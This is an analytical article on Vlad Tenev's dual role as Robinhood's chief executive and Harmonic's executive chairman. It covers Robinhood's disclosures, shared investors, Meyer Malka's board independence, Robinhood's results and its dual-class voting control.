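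Tenev was right to expect that AI would solve the next problem first. The 43% was a forecast of who would solve it, but a single result can't show whether the right figure was 50% or 95%. The timetable in Sequoia's summary was too slow, since the results came after about two years. Achim's 2023 thought experiment, set ten years ahead, was also too cautious, since AI solved the Riemann hypothesis in about three.

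The outcome reflects worse on Harmonic than on the forecast. The founders had bet that a system trained on machine-checked proofs was the way to solve a Millennium Prize problem, but companies with general-purpose models solved one first. OpenAI's result at the 2025 Olympiad had already suggested that this could happen.

Harmonic's other argument for Lean has held up better. Its researchers wrote in the *Aristotle* report that checking a complicated proof in ordinary language can be almost as hard for a person as creating one. That matters more as AI produces more and longer proofs. But Lean is free and general models can write it too, so Harmonic needs to do it better or more cheaply than they do.

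In 2026 Aristotle was still well ahead on at least one specialized test. *Formal-AVS* is a set of 60 Lean theorems about statistical methods that let researchers check a clinical trial's results as it runs, and stop it early, without invalidating its conclusions. Aristotle proved 53 of them. The best general model proved 22 in a single attempt, and no general model proved any of the theorems that linked several functions. The comparison gives Aristotle an advantage, because it searches for a proof step by step and goes back when Lean rejects a step. General models given four rounds to correct their work proved one of those harder theorems.

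## Running Robinhood while chairing Harmonic

Tenev promoted Harmonic while running Robinhood, a brokerage with about 27 million customers. When he announced Harmonic in June 2024, he called it "wholly separate from Robinhood", according to Benzinga, which reported that he was executive chairman "in a non-operating role". Achim, the chief executive, runs Harmonic day to day.

Tenev's title at Harmonic, "executive chairman", is an odd fit with the description of his role as "non-operating". A chair leads the board, and "executive" usually means that the chair also works for the company between board meetings. Tenev's work has included raising money and talking to the press. In July 2025 he announced that investors had valued Harmonic at $875 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood CEO’s AI Math Startup Valued at Nearly $900 Million* (2025), which still called his role non-operating.

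The term means that Tenev does not run Harmonic, but it doesn't limit his hours. It could describe someone who attends a board meeting every other month or someone who spends every weekend with investors. His workload probably comes in bursts. Harmonic completed three funding rounds between September 2024 and November 2025, and investors who already knew Tenev would normally expect to hear from him.

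Baiju Bhatt, Robinhood's other founder, started Aetherflux, a renewable energy company, in October 2023 and became its chief executive. He gave up his executive post at Robinhood the following March but stayed on its board. Tenev, by contrast, remained chief executive of Robinhood and left the running of Harmonic to his co-founder there.

### What Robinhood discloses

Tenev's biographies in Robinhood's April 2026 proxy statement and on the company's *Board of Directors* web page both list the Harmonic post, so shareholders can easily find out about it. Neither indicates how much time the post takes.

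Robinhood's board says it believes that every nominee has the "ability and willingness to devote sufficient time and energy" to a director's duties. Those duties are part-time for most of the ten directors, and the full board met six times in 2025. Being chief executive is a much bigger job, so the statement doesn't show whether Tenev has enough time for it.

The proxy statement also lists related person transactions since January 1, 2025, and none is with Harmonic. The list covers transactions of more than $120,000 in which Robinhood is a party and a director, executive, large shareholder, or member of their household or immediate family has a material interest. Before such a transaction goes ahead, Robinhood's audit committee considers the business reasons for it and whether the terms are fair.

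Robinhood could plausibly become a Harmonic customer. In Harmonic's *Kleiner Perkins Leads Round at $875M Valuation of Math-Based AI Venture* (2025), Achim named financial services and blockchain as industries that could use Aristotle to verify their software. Robinhood works in both, and in February 2026 it launched a test version of its own blockchain. If Robinhood paid Harmonic $200,000 to check that code, the proxy statement would almost certainly have to list the deal. It would not have to list a $100,000 contract or free use of Aristotle by Robinhood's engineers. The list is good evidence that the two companies had no large deal between January 2025 and April 2026, but not that Robinhood never used Aristotle. Harmonic began offering to verify C programs in October 2026, so any contract for that would be too recent for this proxy statement.

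Robinhood Ventures Fund I, a listed fund that lets the public invest in private companies, did not name Harmonic among its holdings. The proxy statement lists ten companies and says the fund expects to add more. One is OpenAI, whose general-purpose models compete with Harmonic's Aristotle. Robinhood's customers could therefore use the fund to invest in a rival of Harmonic, but apparently not in Harmonic.

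The related person rule covers deals with Robinhood, so it doesn't apply to the time Tenev spends on Harmonic. It also doesn't cover outside investments in Harmonic or require Tenev to disclose the size of his stake. A Robinhood shareholder therefore can't use the list of related person deals to work out how much Tenev would gain if Harmonic succeeded.

Tenev held about 48.7 million Robinhood shares in his own name in April 2026. They were worth about $4.6 billion at the price of around $95 that Fortune (2026) reported that June. Investors had valued the whole of Harmonic at $1.45 billion, so Tenev had more than three times as much money in Robinhood as he could have had in Harmonic at that valuation. This gives him a strong reason to look after Robinhood, but he might still choose to spend an extra hour on Harmonic. Its valuation more than quadrupled between September 2024 and November 2025,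 and one person's work can make a larger difference at a small company.

### Investors in both companies

Harmonic raised $295 million in three rounds, according to figures it published with the third. Venture firms that had already invested in Robinhood led all three rounds.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Investors that had also backed Robinhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
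| Series A | September 2024 | $75 million | Sequoia Capital | $325 million | Sequoia, Index Ventures |
| Series B | July 2025 | $100 million | Kleiner Perkins | $875 million | Kleiner Perkins, Sequoia, Index, Ribbit Capital |
| Series C | November 2025 | $120 million | Ribbit Capital | $1.45 billion | Ribbit, Sequoia, Index, Kleiner Perkins |

Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins first invested in Robinhood in a 2018 round that valued it at $5.6 billion, including the new money (Robinhood, 2018). DST Global led that round, and some of its partners later joined Harmonic's Series A. In February 2021, just after the GameStop crisis, funds affiliated with Ribbit bought $501.6 million of Robinhood's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

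Some people have also been involved in both companies. Jan Hammer represented Index on Robinhood's board when the company went public, according to a securities filing reproduced in PortfolioSavvy's *Index Ventures VI (Jersey) LP* (2021). By July 2025 he was an observer on Harmonic's board, which normally means attending meetings without a vote. Andrew Reed, the Sequoia partner on Harmonic's board, is the partner named on Sequoia's page about Tenev, which dates the firm's partnership with him to 2018.

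The two companies' businesses can therefore fairly be called "wholly separate," but the companies share people and investors. Such overlap is common in venture capital, where firms like to back founders who have made money for them before. At the end of June 2025, the Robinhood shares held by people other than its directors and executives were worth about $71.3 billion, according to the company's annual report (*Form 10-K*). An investor who had bought in when Robinhood was valued at $5.6 billion therefore had good reason to consider Tenev's next idea.

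The funding rounds are weaker evidence for Harmonic's technology than they look, because the investors were partly betting on Tenev. Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026) reported that the chipmaker joined the Series C in January 2026. Nvidia has the expertise to judge an AI system for itself, but it also has a commercial reason to invest in AI companies, because they need the chips it sells.

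Most of these overlaps matter little to Robinhood's shareholders. Sequoia, Index and Kleiner Perkins can invest in Harmonic without costing Robinhood anything. None of their partners was on Robinhood's board in 2026, although Ribbit's founder was.

### Meyer Malka's position

Meyer "Micky" Malka, the founder of Ribbit, has been a Robinhood director since March 2022. The Information named him as an early investor in Harmonic. Harmonic's Series B announcement listed Ribbit separately from its "existing backers", so the earlier investment may have been Malka's own rather than his firm's.

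In 2025 Malka was also one of four members of Robinhood's People and Compensation Committee, which sets executive pay, evaluates the chief executive and reviews plans for his succession. If Tenev were spending too much time on Harmonic, this committee would be a natural place to raise it. A director with money in Harmonic might not judge that as freely as one without. This concern would apply to anyone in Malka's position and does not mean that he has done anything wrong.

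Robinhood's board classifies Malka as independent. Under Nasdaq's rules, an independent director must have no relationship that the board thinks would interfere with the director's judgment or independence from management. The board considered that Ribbit had owned more than 5% of Robinhood until it reported a smaller holding at the end of 2024. It also considered Ribbit's financial deals with Robinhood, and Robinhood's routine payments to companies where Malka and three other directors held posts. None of those payments exceeded 5% of the recipient's annual revenue. The board concluded that none of this would affect Malka's judgment.

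Its explanation does not mention Ribbit's investment in Harmonic. It lists only matters that connect a director to Robinhood, while the investment connects a director to Robinhood's chief executive. The definition refers to independence from management, so it is broad enough to cover that connection too. The board may have discussed the investment and considered it too minor to include, which one sentence in the explanation could have made clear.

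The effect is probably small. In April 2026, Malka had an interest in about 10 million Robinhood shares, including some that he or his funds could buy at a fixed price. The interest was worth roughly $900 million at June's share price, after subtracting the cost of buying the fixed-price shares. Some of that belongs to his family or to investors in his funds, and he has hedged part of it against a fall in price. Even so, he and Ribbit would have to own more than 60% of Harmonic for their stake there to be worth $900 million. If Tenev neglected Robinhood, Malka would probably lose more than he could gain from Harmonic.

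The committee also had little to decide about Tenev's pay in 2025, as he received what Robinhood calls a "modest base salary", with no annual cash bonus and no new shares. Others besides Malka contributed to his evaluation. Jonathan Rubinstein, the lead independent director, collected confidential views from every director and from senior executives, passed them on to Tenev and discussed them with the board.

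Venture investors also have a reason to stay on good terms with successful founders, because they compete for access to them. Malka might find it awkward to tell Tenev to spend less time on a company that Ribbit had just funded. Recusal would be a simple remedy. Robinhood's board used it in November 2025, when Malka took no part in its vote on whether he could hedge and pledge some of his Robinhood shares.

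### Divided attention and Robinhood's results

Robinhood's results don't show any obvious harm from Tenev's role at Harmonic, which could take some of his attention away from Robinhood. Its revenue rose about 53%, from $2.95 billion in 2024 to $4.5 billion in 2025, and customers' assets on its platform grew from $193 billion to $322 billion. By June 2026 the share price was more than nine times its 2022 low.

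Some of this growth came from acquisitions and new products rather than from running the existing business well. Customer numbers grew by only about 7%, from 25.2 million to 27 million. Robinhood bought TradePMR, which served financial advisers with more than $40 billion in client assets, in February 2025, and the cryptocurrency exchange Bitstamp that June. Tenev wrote to shareholders that prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcomes of events, had become Robinhood's fastest-growing business line ever. But choosing acquisitions and new products is part of a chief executive's job, so these also count as signs that he was paying attention.

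Robinhood announced layoffs in June 2026, when its shares were down about 13% since the start of the year. Tenev wrote in a memo that Robinhood could not work as a "heavily-layered organization" and had to become "a lean, hyper-focused team". Removing layers of management tends to give the people at the top more to supervise directly, which makes how he divides his time more relevant. The layoffs are not evidence that Harmonic was distracting him, since companies with full-time chief executives cut jobs too.

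Robinhood's results cannot show what the company would have achieved if Tenev had never founded Harmonic. A broker's revenue depends heavily on how much people want to trade, which rises and falls with the markets. Robinhood slumped in 2022, before Harmonic existed, and became much more successful while Tenev was running it and chairing Harmonic. That recovery is weak evidence that Harmonic helped Robinhood, just as a bad year after 2023 would have been weak evidence against his holding both posts.

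More useful evidence would be a particular decision that Robinhood got wrong, or made too late, because Tenev was busy with Harmonic. Robinhood could also benefit from his role there. It is building its own AI investing assistant, Cortex, and its proxy statement lists emerging technology, including AI, among the skills Tenev brings to the board. What he learns at Harmonic may help him judge which AI products are worth building, though Cortex is very different from a theorem prover.

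### What other shareholders can do

A Robinhood shareholder who objected to Tenev's second post could do little about it by voting. Robinhood has two main kinds of shares: Class A shares, which trade on the stock exchange and carry one vote each, and Class B shares, which carry ten. Only Tenev, Bhatt and entities related to them hold Class B shares. In April 2026 there were about 791 million Class A and 110 million Class B shares, so Class B made up about 12% of the shares but carried about 58% of the votes.

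Tenev and Bhatt have agreed to vote for each other as directors and against each other's removal. A director needs a majority of the votes cast, so Tenev would win by about 58% to 42% even if every shareholder except the two founders voted against him. The other shareholders have more than the 25% of votes needed to call a special meeting, but not enough to win a vote there against both founders.

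The founders' agreement protects Tenev's seat on the board but not his job as chief executive, which the board controls. The board considers eight of its ten directors independent, and together those eight could ask him to give up Harmonic or replace him at Robinhood. They would then face re-election within a year, with the founders holding most of the votes. If the two founders disagreed about another director, they would have to follow the decision of the nominating committee, whose three members are all independent.

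On other matters, the proxy statement suggests that Bhatt can vote as he likes. This is Tenev's main vulnerability, because he controls only about 26% of the votes and Bhatt controls about 32%. If Bhatt supported a resolution to limit the chief executive's outside posts, it could pass with less than half of the remaining votes. But such resolutions are usually only advisory in the United States, and Bhatt seems unlikely to support one, since he started Aetherflux while he was still a Robinhood executive.

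Shareholders can also question Tenev directly. Before each annual meeting they submit questions online and vote for the ones they like, and Robinhood answers a selection of the most popular. Those who don't like the answer can sell their shares. Any Class B shares that remain in August 2036 will turn into Class A shares with one vote each, which would give other shareholders a larger share of the vote.
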